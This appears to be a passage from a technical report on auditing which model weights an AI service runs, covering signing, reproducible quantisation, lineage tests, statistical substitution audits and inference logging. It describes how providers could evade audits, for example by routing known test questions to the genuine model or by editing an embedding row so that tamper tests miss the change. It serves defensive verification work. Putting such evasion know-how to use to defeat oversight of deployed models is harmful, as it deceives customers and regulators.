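Publishers have adopted model signing faster than the people who run models have adopted checking. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype, built by Google and its model-sharing site Kaggle, that signs each model during upload under the uploader's account. The signature identifies the uploader, who may not have trained the model. When models are served, checks on the downloaded copies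 are still manual, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), although a Sigstore tool can add a check to services that staff have labelled for it.

NVIDIA also writes that signing improves traceability with a "verifiable chain of custody", but lawyers use that phrase to mean something broader. The signature establishes that files left the publisher in a certain form, but it doesn't record who held them afterwards. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that Sigstore's log doesn't show which site distributed a file either. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), existing checks cover the model file but not the libraries and hardware drivers around it, which can also affect what the model computes.

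Sharif's draft goes further than OMS by proposing a chain of signed records from the training data through the weights, the quantised copy and the deployment to each individual answer. The quantisation record contains the hashes of the source weights, the quantised file and the quantising program, along with the largest and average error in each layer. Sharif submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, but the IETF has not adopted it. The draft has no separate field for an adapter. Liu and Tsai also point out that it doesn't require the calibration data that shaped the quantised file. A hash of the quantising program identifies it, but doesn't show someone with a different kind of computer how to build an equivalent.

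A machine-learning bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model. OWASP CycloneDX's format can identify a particular 4-bit file by its repository, version and file name. It also has a place for the model's ancestors, where the guide recommends recording quantisation, format conversion and adapters. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for such inventories, including a hash of the model and information about any model it came from. The list is voluntary, lets an author enter "unknown" when they cannot access the file, and has no element for quantisation settings. An inventory also depends on its author's honesty, because a false claim that a 4-bit model came from a certain 16-bit file would look identical to a true one. Someone has to repeat the quantisation to check the claim.

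### How block quantisation chooses its numbers

Quantisers usually set a separate step size, also called the scale, for each small block of weights. The whole number stored for each weight is its code.

In this example, a block has four weights, and each 4-bit code can run from −8 to 7. The quantiser tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total squared error. The table compares two of those scales.

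| Scale | Code for 0.12 | Code for −0.327 | Code for 0.48 | Code for 0.70 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | −3 | 5 | 7 | 0.00153 |
| 0.12 | 1 | −3 | 4 | 6 | 0.00149 |

With a scale of 0.10, the model would compute with 0.10, −0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. With 0.12, it would use 0.12, −0.36, 0.48 and 0.72. The quantiser picks 0.12 by a small margin. If the totals had been even closer, a tiny rounding difference in the arithmetic could have changed the scale, and therefore two of the four codes.

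Many quantisers also count some errors more heavily. They run the model over sample text, measure how much each weight matters to the model's computations, and save the results in a file called an importance matrix. If the error on the second weight counted double, the totals would become 0.00226 for a scale of 0.10 and 0.00258 for 0.12, so the quantiser would choose 0.10. The same weights can therefore produce different quantised files depending on the sample text.

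### Rebuilding published files

Liu and Tsai studied quantised models in GGUF, a file format for llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. They identified five inputs that determine such a file:

- the full-precision weights
- the recipe, which sets the number format for each array of weights
- the calibration input, here the importance matrix
- the parts that aren't weights, such as the tokenizer, the chat template and the metadata
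- the environment, meaning the version of the quantiser, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the settings for decimal arithmetic

The environment matters because computers can round at different points. To calculate *a* × *b* + *c*, one program rounds the product before adding *c*, while another rounds only at the end. For example, 1.23 × 1.45 is 1.7835, which rounds to 1.78 at three significant digits. Adding −1.78 gives 0 if the program has already rounded, and 0.0035 if it hasn't. Combining the multiplication and addition so that only the final result is rounded is called floating-point contraction, and some compilers do it by default.

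Liu and Tsai quantised a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on an Apple computer and on a Linux computer with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs. Repeated runs on one machine always produced the same file, but the two machines produced different files in three of the four formats. The exception was an 8-bit format that doesn't search for the best scale. When they turned contraction off, all four formats matched across the machines. The change raised perplexity by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. A proposal to make this setting standard in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

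They also checked how many publishers disclose enough for someone else to repeat the quantisation. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and excluded two that contained no weight file. None of the remaining 198 recorded all the necessary inputs. The source weights and calibration data were in principle available for up to 148 of them. Nineteen listed the llama.cpp version on the model card (the page describing the model), but none listed the compiler, processor type or contraction setting, partly because GGUF has no field for these. Rebuilding may still be possible, because a determined checker can try likely settings until the hashes match.

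Liu and Tsai tried this on eight files from four repositories, all by bartowski, a publisher who discloses more than most. They used the published full-precision weights and importance matrix, and the llama.cpp version listed on the card. The table shows how many arrays of weights matched exactly on the x86 machine, where contraction was already off by default in the newer versions. They then added the publisher's recipe wherever it differed from the standard one.

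| File | Arrays in the file | Matching with the card's information | Matching with the recipe added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 441 | 341 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 441 | 393 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 339 | 339 | not needed |
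| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 339 | 170 | not needed |

Seven of the eight files matched exactly when both omitted settings, the recipe and contraction, were correct. The recipe was necessary because a label such as "Q4_K_M" stands for a mixture of formats, and this publisher had changed the standard mixture. For one small Qwen model, Liu and Tsai rebuilt all 23 published versions with the recipe and none without it.

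The effect of contraction is clearer on the Apple machine. For the smallest model's 4-bit file, 140 of the 335 arrays matched with the default settings. Adding the recipe alone raised that to 193, turning contraction off alone raised it to 260, and doing both gave all 335. Two of the 8-bit files still failed to match on that machine because of one array in each. In all-zero blocks, the two types of processor had stored different codes for the same values.

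The eighth file came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapted itself to the processor of the machine that built it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, but none reproduced the file, and they never found the publisher's settings. A firm that waits for a dispute before working out how it made its 4-bit copy could also be unable to reproduce it.

Calibration data can cause a similar problem. Liu and Tsai recomputed one importance matrix from the sample text that its publisher had linked. None of the 186 entries exactly matched those in the published matrix, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. Using the recomputed matrix instead changed 141 of the 335 arrays in the quantised model. The firm therefore has to keep the importance matrix itself, not just the sample text.

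If the hypothetical firm had deleted its 4-bit file but kept hashes of the weights from March, it could quantise the 16-bit file again and compare the hashes. A match would show that it had recovered the March weights exactly. Liu and Tsai read the publisher's recipe from the finished file, but the firm would have deleted its own, so it would need the recipe from another record. Without any hashes from March, the firm could make a plausible copy but would have nothing to compare it with. The hashes should cover each array of weights separately, because llama.cpp's quantiser writes the importance matrix's file path into the output file, and a different path changes the hash of the whole file even if the weights are identical.

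Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever quantises a model sign a manifest of all five inputs. Others could then rebuild the file and publish whether it matched. Signing only the finished file would prove who made it, but not that it came faithfully from the stated source. Their tests covered llama.cpp on ordinary processors, with models of up to 14 billion weights. They did not test GPTQ or AWQ, quantisation methods that run on graphics processors, and whether exact rebuilding works with those methods is an open question. This gap matters for large commercial services, which tend to run on graphics processors.

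### Telling tampering from harmless differences

If nobody recorded the environment, a legitimate rebuild may differ slightly from the original, and the checker has to judge whether the difference is harmless. Liu and Tsai measured such harmless differences in a 4-bit copy. Changing the contraction setting affected 0.22% of the weights, and the typical affected weight moved by 1.4% of the standard deviation of the weights in its array. Tampering with a stored code moves the weight by at least one quantisation step, typically about 27% of the standard deviation. Counting the weights that moved by more than 10% of the standard deviation therefore separates most tampering from harmless variation.

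The method has a detection floor, the smallest amount of tampering it can reliably find. When the checker knew which two environments were involved, the floor was 0.02% of the weights in an array. When the checker had to allow for five pairs of environments, it was 0.2% of the model's weights. At that level, about two million altered codes could go undetected in a 1.5-billion-weight model.

Those figures assume that the tamperer picks weights at random. Liu and Tsai also deliberately changed one row of the table that links tokens to the model's internal numbers. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. The attack failed on one of three prompts, but the two successes show that a file can pass these tests after someone has changed the model's answers. An exact match would rule out such changes, but it shows only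 that the quantisation was faithful. Malicious full-precision weights would still pass if the firm quantised them honestly.

### Adapters merged into the weights

The missing adapter complicates these checks. If the firm stored it separately, the main weight file can match its hash while the adapter is in a folder that the manifest doesn't cover. If the firm merged it, every matrix *W* that the adapter changes has become *W* + *BA*, and its hash no longer matches the original. The firm then has to sign the new weights, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* notes for fine-tuning in general.

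An expert who has the original weights and the adapter can repeat the merge and compare hashes. As with quantisation, the record has to include the settings, such as the number format and the factor by which the software multiplied *BA*. It also has to include the order of operations, because the same weights and adapter can produce different models. For example, suppose a weight is 0.0537, the quantisation step is 0.02 and the adapter adds 0.004. If the firm merges first, the weight becomes 0.0577, which quantises to 0.06. If it quantises first and keeps the adapter separate, the model uses 0.06 + 0.004 = 0.064. In the merged copy, rounding has removed the adapter's effect on this weight. If the adapter moves another weight past a rounding boundary, rounding may exaggerate the effect instead.

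If the adapter is lost but the original and merged 16-bit files both survive, the expert can subtract the original from the merged version. For a LoRA of rank 16, the difference should be very close to a matrix of rank 16, which is a sum of 16 matrices that are each a column multiplied by a row. Rounding adds a little noise, but a much higher rank would suggest that the firm had changed something else. After 4-bit quantisation, the rounding errors may be larger than the adapter's contribution, so the subtraction may not reveal much.

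### Testing whether one model descends from another

If no hash matches and no known sequence of steps turns one file into the other, an analyst can still check whether the two models share an ancestor. If they have the same architecture, the simplest test is to calculate the correlation between the entries of corresponding weight matrices. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a model and its fine-tuned copy correlate closely. Two unrelated 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of random entries would normally have a correlation within about 0.0005 of zero.

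A permutation test expresses the comparison as a probability. A developer can renumber the neurons in a hidden layer without changing what the model computes, as long as the surrounding weights move with them. If two developers trained their models separately from random starting weights, neuron 17 in one has no special relationship to neuron 17 in the other. The analyst measures the similarity with the neurons in their existing order, then again after each of 9,999 random renumberings of one model. If the existing order gives the highest similarity, the chance of that happening with independent models is 1 in 10,000. A copier can defeat the basic test by shuffling the neurons, so the analyst should first try to match them by what they do.

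Other tests compare activity inside the models. *AttnDiff* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ by one word, which makes one of them contradictory. It records each model's attention, which is how much the model draws on each earlier token when processing the next, and subtracts one prompt's pattern from the other's. In a pilot comparison, the contradictions changed attention in similar ways across models derived from Meta's Llama-2-7B, but differently in Qwen2.5-7B. Models with shared ancestry also clustered together in a plot of more models. But similar activations are weaker evidence than matching weights, because unrelated models can develop similar internal patterns, as Bakker and Louizos's portable probes show.

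A dispute in July 2025 shows how hard it is to prove from summary statistics that one model descends from another. Huawei had just released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. On 4 July an anonymous author using the name HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which accused Huawei of building Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The architectures differ too much to compare every weight directly, so the paper compared how weights were distributed in corresponding parts of the two models. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the correlation for the attention layers was 0.927, and that the accusation also cited a 2024 Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code.

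HonestAGI also found similarities in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. For comparison, it examined Qwen2.5-14B and another Qwen model, which differed from each other much more. HonestAGI concluded that Huawei had probably "upcycled" Qwen2.5-14B by copying its layers into the experts of a larger model and then training that model further.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day. It said that Pangu was not based on further training of another company's model, and that the lab had made important innovations in the architecture, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that the lab also said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The lab said it had referred to other open-source projects for the code, in line with the applicable standards, according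 to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though archived copies remain.

The copyright notice is consistent with both accounts, since a company can reuse published code and still train its own weights. The correlation of 0.927 is harder to explain away, but it means little unless we know how often unrelated models score as high. Developers often use similar designs and training methods, which could give their weights similar distributions. The paper calls the chance of an independent match in the feed-forward layers extremely low, but it bases this on one contrasting pair. It also argues that the fingerprint is durable because the resemblance survived Huawei's reported training on 13 trillion tokens, but this assumes that Pangu came from Qwen. A better test would have scored many related and unrelated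 pairs of models with known histories and compared the score for Pangu and Qwen with theirs.

Even a reliable test would prove only common descent. It wouldn't by itself show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. It also wouldn't detect every kind of copying, because a developer can train a new model from random weights on another model's answers. In the hypothetical case, the 16-bit file, the March model and a harmless version retrained in May would all test as related.

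## Testing which model a live service is running

A hash can show that two files match, but the hypothetical firm's users never received a file, only answers to their questions. To find out which weights the service is running, an outsider can send the same questions to it and to a reference copy, then compare the answers.

The comparison has to be statistical because services normally pick each token at random from the model's probabilities, so one model can answer the same question differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the service should always pick the most probable token, but the answers can still differ. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 questions to commercial services at temperature zero, and the outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of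 the models.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor starts from the null hypothesis that the service and the reference copy produce answers with the same probabilities, and rejects it if the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Gao and colleagues measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy:

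MMD = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are two answers from the reference copy, and *y* and *y*′ are two from the service, all to the same prompt. E means the average, and the function *k* scores how similar two answers are. The MMD is the average similarity between two reference answers, plus the average between two service answers, minus twice the average between a reference answer and a service answer. It is zero if both sets of answers come from the same model. For *k*, Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers have the same token.

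Suppose the reference copy answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the service answers "the dog sat" and "a dog sat". The two answers within each set agree in two positions. The four pairs across the sets agree in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. To check whether 2 is unusually high, the auditor shuffles the answers between the sets and recalculates. Both of the other ways to split these four answers into pairs give −1. But the true split would score highest of the three a third of the time by chance, so four answers are too few to show a difference. With hundreds of answers, the auditor can reject the null hypothesis if the true split scores higher than 95% of the shuffles.

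A test's power is how often it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test's median power was 77.4% against quantised copies and copies with watermarked text. It also detected fine-tuning in a small Llama model more than half the time after 42 steps of training on computer code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An auditor may therefore notice fine-tuning without knowing what it was for.

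In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each is one company's service for one model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven deviated from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test doesn't reveal the cause of a deviation, and only two of the nine companies had disclosed a change that would affect the outputs.

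Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes the same test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known commercial models. Answers from one service's purported GPT-5 differed statistically from the official model's. The paper warns against treating a pass as proof that a service provides the model it claims to offer, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

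### Quantised copies and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues tried several tests on providers that deliberately cheated. They trained text classifiers to distinguish four models' answers from those of their 8-bit copies, but accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores also barely changed. One 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Asking a model what it is reveals at most its family and developer, and a provider can change the answer with one line of standing instructions.

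The MMD test did better on larger models, but not when the provider substituted only some of the time. When an 8-bit copy answered 20% of requests, the test raised an alarm no more often than it would with no substitution. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when the 8-bit copy answered every request, so power varied widely around the median of 77.4%.

Partial substitution is hard to detect because the MMD is a squared distance. If a fraction *ρ* of answers come from another model, the average answer moves only *ρ* of the way towards that model's average, so the MMD is *ρ*² of its value under full substitution. That is 4% when *ρ* is 20% and 1% when *ρ* is 10%. Random error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so an auditor would need about 25 times as many answers to catch 20% substitution as to catch full substitution, and 100 times as many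 to catch 10%.

A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only test reliably catches a determined provider, and see more promise in trusted hardware.

### Honest services that differ from the reference copy

An honest provider may use a different temperature from the auditor's, penalise repeated words, or add standing instructions. Any of these changes the answers without changing the weights. The auditor therefore needs a composite null hypothesis, which is that the claimed model produced the answers under at least one configuration on a list of legitimate ones. Gao and colleagues listed two configurations, Meta's weights at full precision and at 16 bits, and counted an endpoint as deviating only if it differed from both. False alarms are rare because an honest endpoint matches one of the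 two. However, the test has lower power, because it detects a substitute only if its answers differ from those of every configuration on the list.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, found a way to allow for many more configurations. Their idea is that an honest change of settings shifts all the answers together, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that look wrong by themselves. The auditor runs each answer through the claimed model and calculates how surprising each token is, as the negative logarithm of its probability. The score for an answer is

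*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where the model's own probabilities give the expected surprise and the standard deviation. The auditor next picks the one temperature that brings the scores for the whole batch closest to an average of zero, which removes most of the shared shift. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. The limit on that count comes from simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 configurations, and the auditor uses the most lenient limit any of them requires.

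The auditor needs the weights of the claimed model, but needs only text from the service. If the model is closed, only people with a reference copy, such as the regulator in the hypothetical case, can run the test.

Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 honest endpoints serving a Qwen or a Gemma model. With 200 requests per audit, the highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%. When another model answered 10% of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. An MMD test with the same allowance for legitimate configurations never detected the 10% substitution they tried it on.

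### How many requests an auditor needs

If 10% of requests go to another model, an auditor who sends 29 requests has a 95% chance of receiving at least one substituted answer, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The auditor still has to recognise it. Suppose 1% of genuine answers look odd, compared with 30% of substituted ones. A service running only the genuine model would then give about two odd answers in 200, and the chance of more than five would be below 2%, so the auditor sets the limit at five.

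If a service substituted another model 10% of the time, about 20 of the 200 answers would be substituted and 180 would be genuine. On average, six of the substituted answers and 1.8 of the genuine ones would look odd. The expected total of 7.8 is above the limit, but because the actual total varies, the auditor would catch the service about 80% of the time. With limits set by the same method, the auditor would catch it 55% of the time with 100 requests and 97% with 400. If only 5% of requests went to the other model, the detection rate with 400 requests would be 65%.

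The rates Mei and colleagues measured depend heavily on the substitute. In these tests, the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B and the answers were of ordinary length.

| Substitute | Share of requests | Caught with 100 requests | With 200 | With 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5% | 73% | 94% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Previous Qwen release, outside provider | 5% | 13% | 19% | 30% |
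| Previous Qwen release, outside provider | 10% | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Previous Qwen release, developer's own service | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Previous Qwen release, developer's own service | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The last four rows involve the same older model from two different services, so detection also depends on how the provider serves the substitute. Sending more requests doesn't help detect the developer's version, which the test caught at most 7% of the time even when that version answered a quarter of the requests.

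The list of legitimate configurations also determines what counts as the same model. Mei and colleagues included quantised weights, and on short answers the services that ran 4-bit copies failed the test at most 1.3% of the time. That suits a customer who only wants the right model, but a pass wouldn't show a regulator whether the firm was serving a 4-bit or a 16-bit version, which can determine whether a finding about one SAE feature carries over. The regulator could remove quantised copies from the list, but would then have to check that the test could distinguish them from the 16-bit version. The substitutes were all different models, so the results don't show how often the test would detect an adapter added to the claimed model.

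Failing an audit doesn't prove that the weights differ either. One service that openly adds its own standing instructions failed 79% of audits that used short answers and 99% of those that used longer ones.

### Marking the model in advance

If a provider cooperates before launch, an auditor can make its models easier to tell apart. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, do this with the short reasoning summaries that some services show beside an answer. The auditor secretly assigns each model a set of tokens covering about 30% of the vocabulary, then trains an adapter that makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries. To check a response later, the auditor needs only the claimed model's name, the summary and the secret key. The auditor counts how many of the summary's tokens belong to the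 claimed model's set and compares that number with the model's usual count.

With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the test caught on average 99.9% of substitutions on maths questions, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. The lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. For three of the four models, the test caught at least 91% of summaries from 8-bit and 4-bit copies. For the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion weights, it caught only 4% of summaries from the 8-bit copy on programming questions.

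The test identifies only the model that wrote the summary, so a dishonest provider could have a cheaper model write the answer. A substitute model can also learn to imitate the marked summaries. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on examples, up to 63% of its summaries passed. The method could have helped the regulator only if the firm had joined the scheme before March, and the summary adapter would then have been another component of the deployed model to preserve.

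### Tracking silent updates

An auditor who only wants to know whether a service has changed can use the service's earlier outputs as the baseline instead of a reference copy. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) did this with services that report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and recorded the logarithms of those probabilities. These values vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers averaged them over many requests and compared the averages from two periods.

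In laboratory tests, this method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. Small LoRA adapters were harder to detect because, after 16 steps, they had moved one model's weights less than a thousandth as far as ordinary fine-tuning had. Those adapters had barely been trained, and one that gave a chatbot a new ability would probably be easier to detect.

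Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They couldn't confirm any, because two companies didn't reply and two others declined to give details. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

An auditor who chooses the right prompts can detect a model change from text alone. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts at which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. At temperature *T*, a token with score *s* has a probability proportional to *e*^(*s*/*T*). If two tokens both score 10, the service picks each half the time. If an update raises one score to 10.01 and *T* is 0.001, that token becomes *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the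 other, and the auditor will notice within a dozen requests. The same update would have no visible effect on a prompt where one token was already far ahead. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods, and the team used it on 131 endpoints.

Both methods show that something changed, but not whether it was the weights, the instructions or the machines. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed that the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary can narrow this down. The model's last weight matrix limits which combinations of probabilities are possible. If the probabilities change but stay within the same limits, the provider has probably changed its hidden instructions or an earlier part of the model. Outsiders can seldom run this test now because, as Cai and colleagues note, several large providers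 have since removed or restricted the feature that let outsiders reconstruct the full set of probabilities.

### How the same weights can behave differently

Hardware and serving software can change a model's answer even when the weights and the question stay the same. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked a Qwen model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. On one combination of software and processor, the model gave "No" a probability of 62%. On another, it gave "Yes" and "No" equal probability, and on a third it gave "Yes" 56%.

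Wimbauer and colleagues used such differences to identify the software and hardware running a model from the text it produced. They ran three small models on 30 combinations of serving program, attention software and Nvidia processor, and trained classifiers on the answers. At temperature zero, the classifiers identified all three components every time, with as few as 113 prompts. At a temperature of 0.9, accuracy fell to 76% for the serving program, 58% for the processor and 46% for the attention software. The tester must know the model and its standing instructions and must already have run the candidate systems, so the method usually can't be used on large companies' private systems. In a dispute, it could help an expert choose the hardware and software for rerunning an old conversation.

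Faults in a service can have much larger effects. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, and Anthropic traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Kellogg (2025) summarises the bugs in *Anthropic full postmortem*: one sent requests to the wrong servers, one corrupted the output, and one affected how Google's TPU chips shortlisted the most probable tokens. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, according to its public record, *Model output quality* (2025).

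The corruption and shortlisting bugs are the clearest examples of behaviour changing while the weights stayed the same. The misrouted requests went to servers for very long inputs, and Kellogg guesses that those servers ran a differently trained version of the model. Kellogg also says the routing was "sticky", so a session that went to the wrong server tended to stay there. In the worked example, every request had an independent 10% chance of substitution. With sticky routing, an auditor who sent all 200 requests in one session might see only genuine answers or only substituted ones, so spreading the requests over many sessions is safer.

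InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a similar episode in spring 2026 that involved no change to the weights. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, and introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company had also told the model to keep its answers short, and later measured a 3% drop on one evaluation from that instruction. The API, which programmers use to reach the model directly, was unaffected. An auditor who had tested only the API would have found nothing wrong, so a test meant for a dispute should use the same product as the people involved.

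### Using these tests for past conduct

All of these tests describe the service when it produced the answers. If the regulator tests the firm's chatbot in June and the answers match the 16-bit file, the firm could still have been serving something else in March.

The March transcripts may help a little, because an expert could compute Mei and colleagues' score from just a prompt, an answer and the weights. But the expert would need everything the model received, including the firm's hidden instructions. Accusers also select the most alarming conversations, and the answers in those might look odd even if they came from the claimed model.

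A test recorded in March would be much stronger evidence. Suppose a consumer group had sent the chatbot several hundred ordinary questions that month, in separate sessions, and had saved the answers, settings and times along with a timestamped hash of the whole record. In June the regulator's expert could put the same questions to the 16-bit file and use a two-sample test to compare its answers with the March ones. If the group had also kept tracking token probabilities, the expert could check whether the service had changed between the group's test and the disputed conversations.

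## Logging inference and replaying it later

A test recorded in March would show what the service was running that month, but the regulator is asking about particular conversations. The firm could have tied each conversation to the weights that produced it by logging each answer and everything that went into it. An expert could then replay the conversation by running the same input through the reference copy and comparing the result with the logged answer. On most services, identical weights don't always give identical answers, so a difference alone wouldn't prove that the models differed. The expert also needs to know how much difference is normal.

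### What the log has to hold

An answer depends on the weights, the input and the way the software picks each token. A log that supports replay therefore needs:

- the exact input tokens, including the system instructions, any retrieved text and the earlier turns of the conversation
- hashes of the weight file that the server loaded and of any adapter
- the number format of the weights and of the values the model caches while it works
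- the sampling settings, such as temperature, and the random seed
- the output tokens
- the time

The firm should store tokens as well as text, because a tokenizer update can split the same text into different tokens. It should also store the retrieved passages themselves, because the documents may have changed by June.

These entries let an expert repeat the calculation approximately, but repeating it bit for bit requires more information. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models on rented Nvidia processors and found that repeated runs gave identical results when five things matched: the type of processor, the weights in the format served, the way the firm had split the model across processors, the software versions, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. The first four rarely change while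 a service is running, so the firm can record them once per release. Batch size changes constantly, but recording it adds only one whole number per step. If the server reads some users' prompts in the same step as it writes other users' answers, the log also needs the length of each request in the batch and the stage it had reached.

A record of software versions can leave out which kernel (a small program that runs on the graphics processor) performed a calculation. Serving programs often contain several kernels for the same calculation and choose one when they start. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, ran an 8-bit Qwen model on one processor and changed only the kernel that multiplies matrices. Each kernel reproduced its own answers after a restart, but in the largest comparison none of the 64 answers matched between the two kernels. The serving program records its choice of kernel only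 in its most detailed logs. For a later comparison, Chen copied the kernel's name from those logs into a manifest, along with hashes of the prompts, checkpoint and tokenizer. The analysis script compared two runs only if every entry was present and consistent. Logs meant for a dispute could be checked the same way.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1,012. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair gives 1,000 and the second gives 8, and the total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

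On a busy service, the order of addition depends on how many people are using it. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor with two computing units that adds the four numbers in each row. If there is only one row, each unit adds half of it and the two totals are then combined, as in the paired sum. If there are four rows, each unit handles whole rows and adds from left to right. Other people's requests can therefore change the total for a user's row.

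Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identified changes in batch size as the main reason that services give inconsistent answers at temperature zero. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got the same bits every time, which was evidence against many engineers' explanation that computing units finish in an unpredictable order. It then gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

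In Cankaya's experiments, exact replay often required the same number of other requests in the batch, but never the same content in those requests. A firm can therefore let an expert replay one user's conversation exactly without disclosing anyone else's.

Once two answers to the same request differ by one token, the rest of their text usually differs too. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they seldom agreed again for more than a token or two. An expert who generates a new answer with the reference copy could therefore get a very different text even if the copy is the right model. It is better to feed in the logged answer and check, at each position, which token the model would have generated next.

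This forced replay is also quick, because the model can process the whole conversation in one pass instead of writing one token at a time. But a single pass groups the additions differently. Chen ran the same model both ways with the same kernel, and the favoured token differed at 8.6% of positions.

A few kernels can give different results for the same input because their computing units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this only in some models with whole-number quantisation. One Qwen model, quantised with GPTQ, gave varying results with one kernel and identical results with another. The hypothetical firm served a 4-bit model, so exact replay of its answers may depend on which kernel it used.

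### What exact repeatability costs

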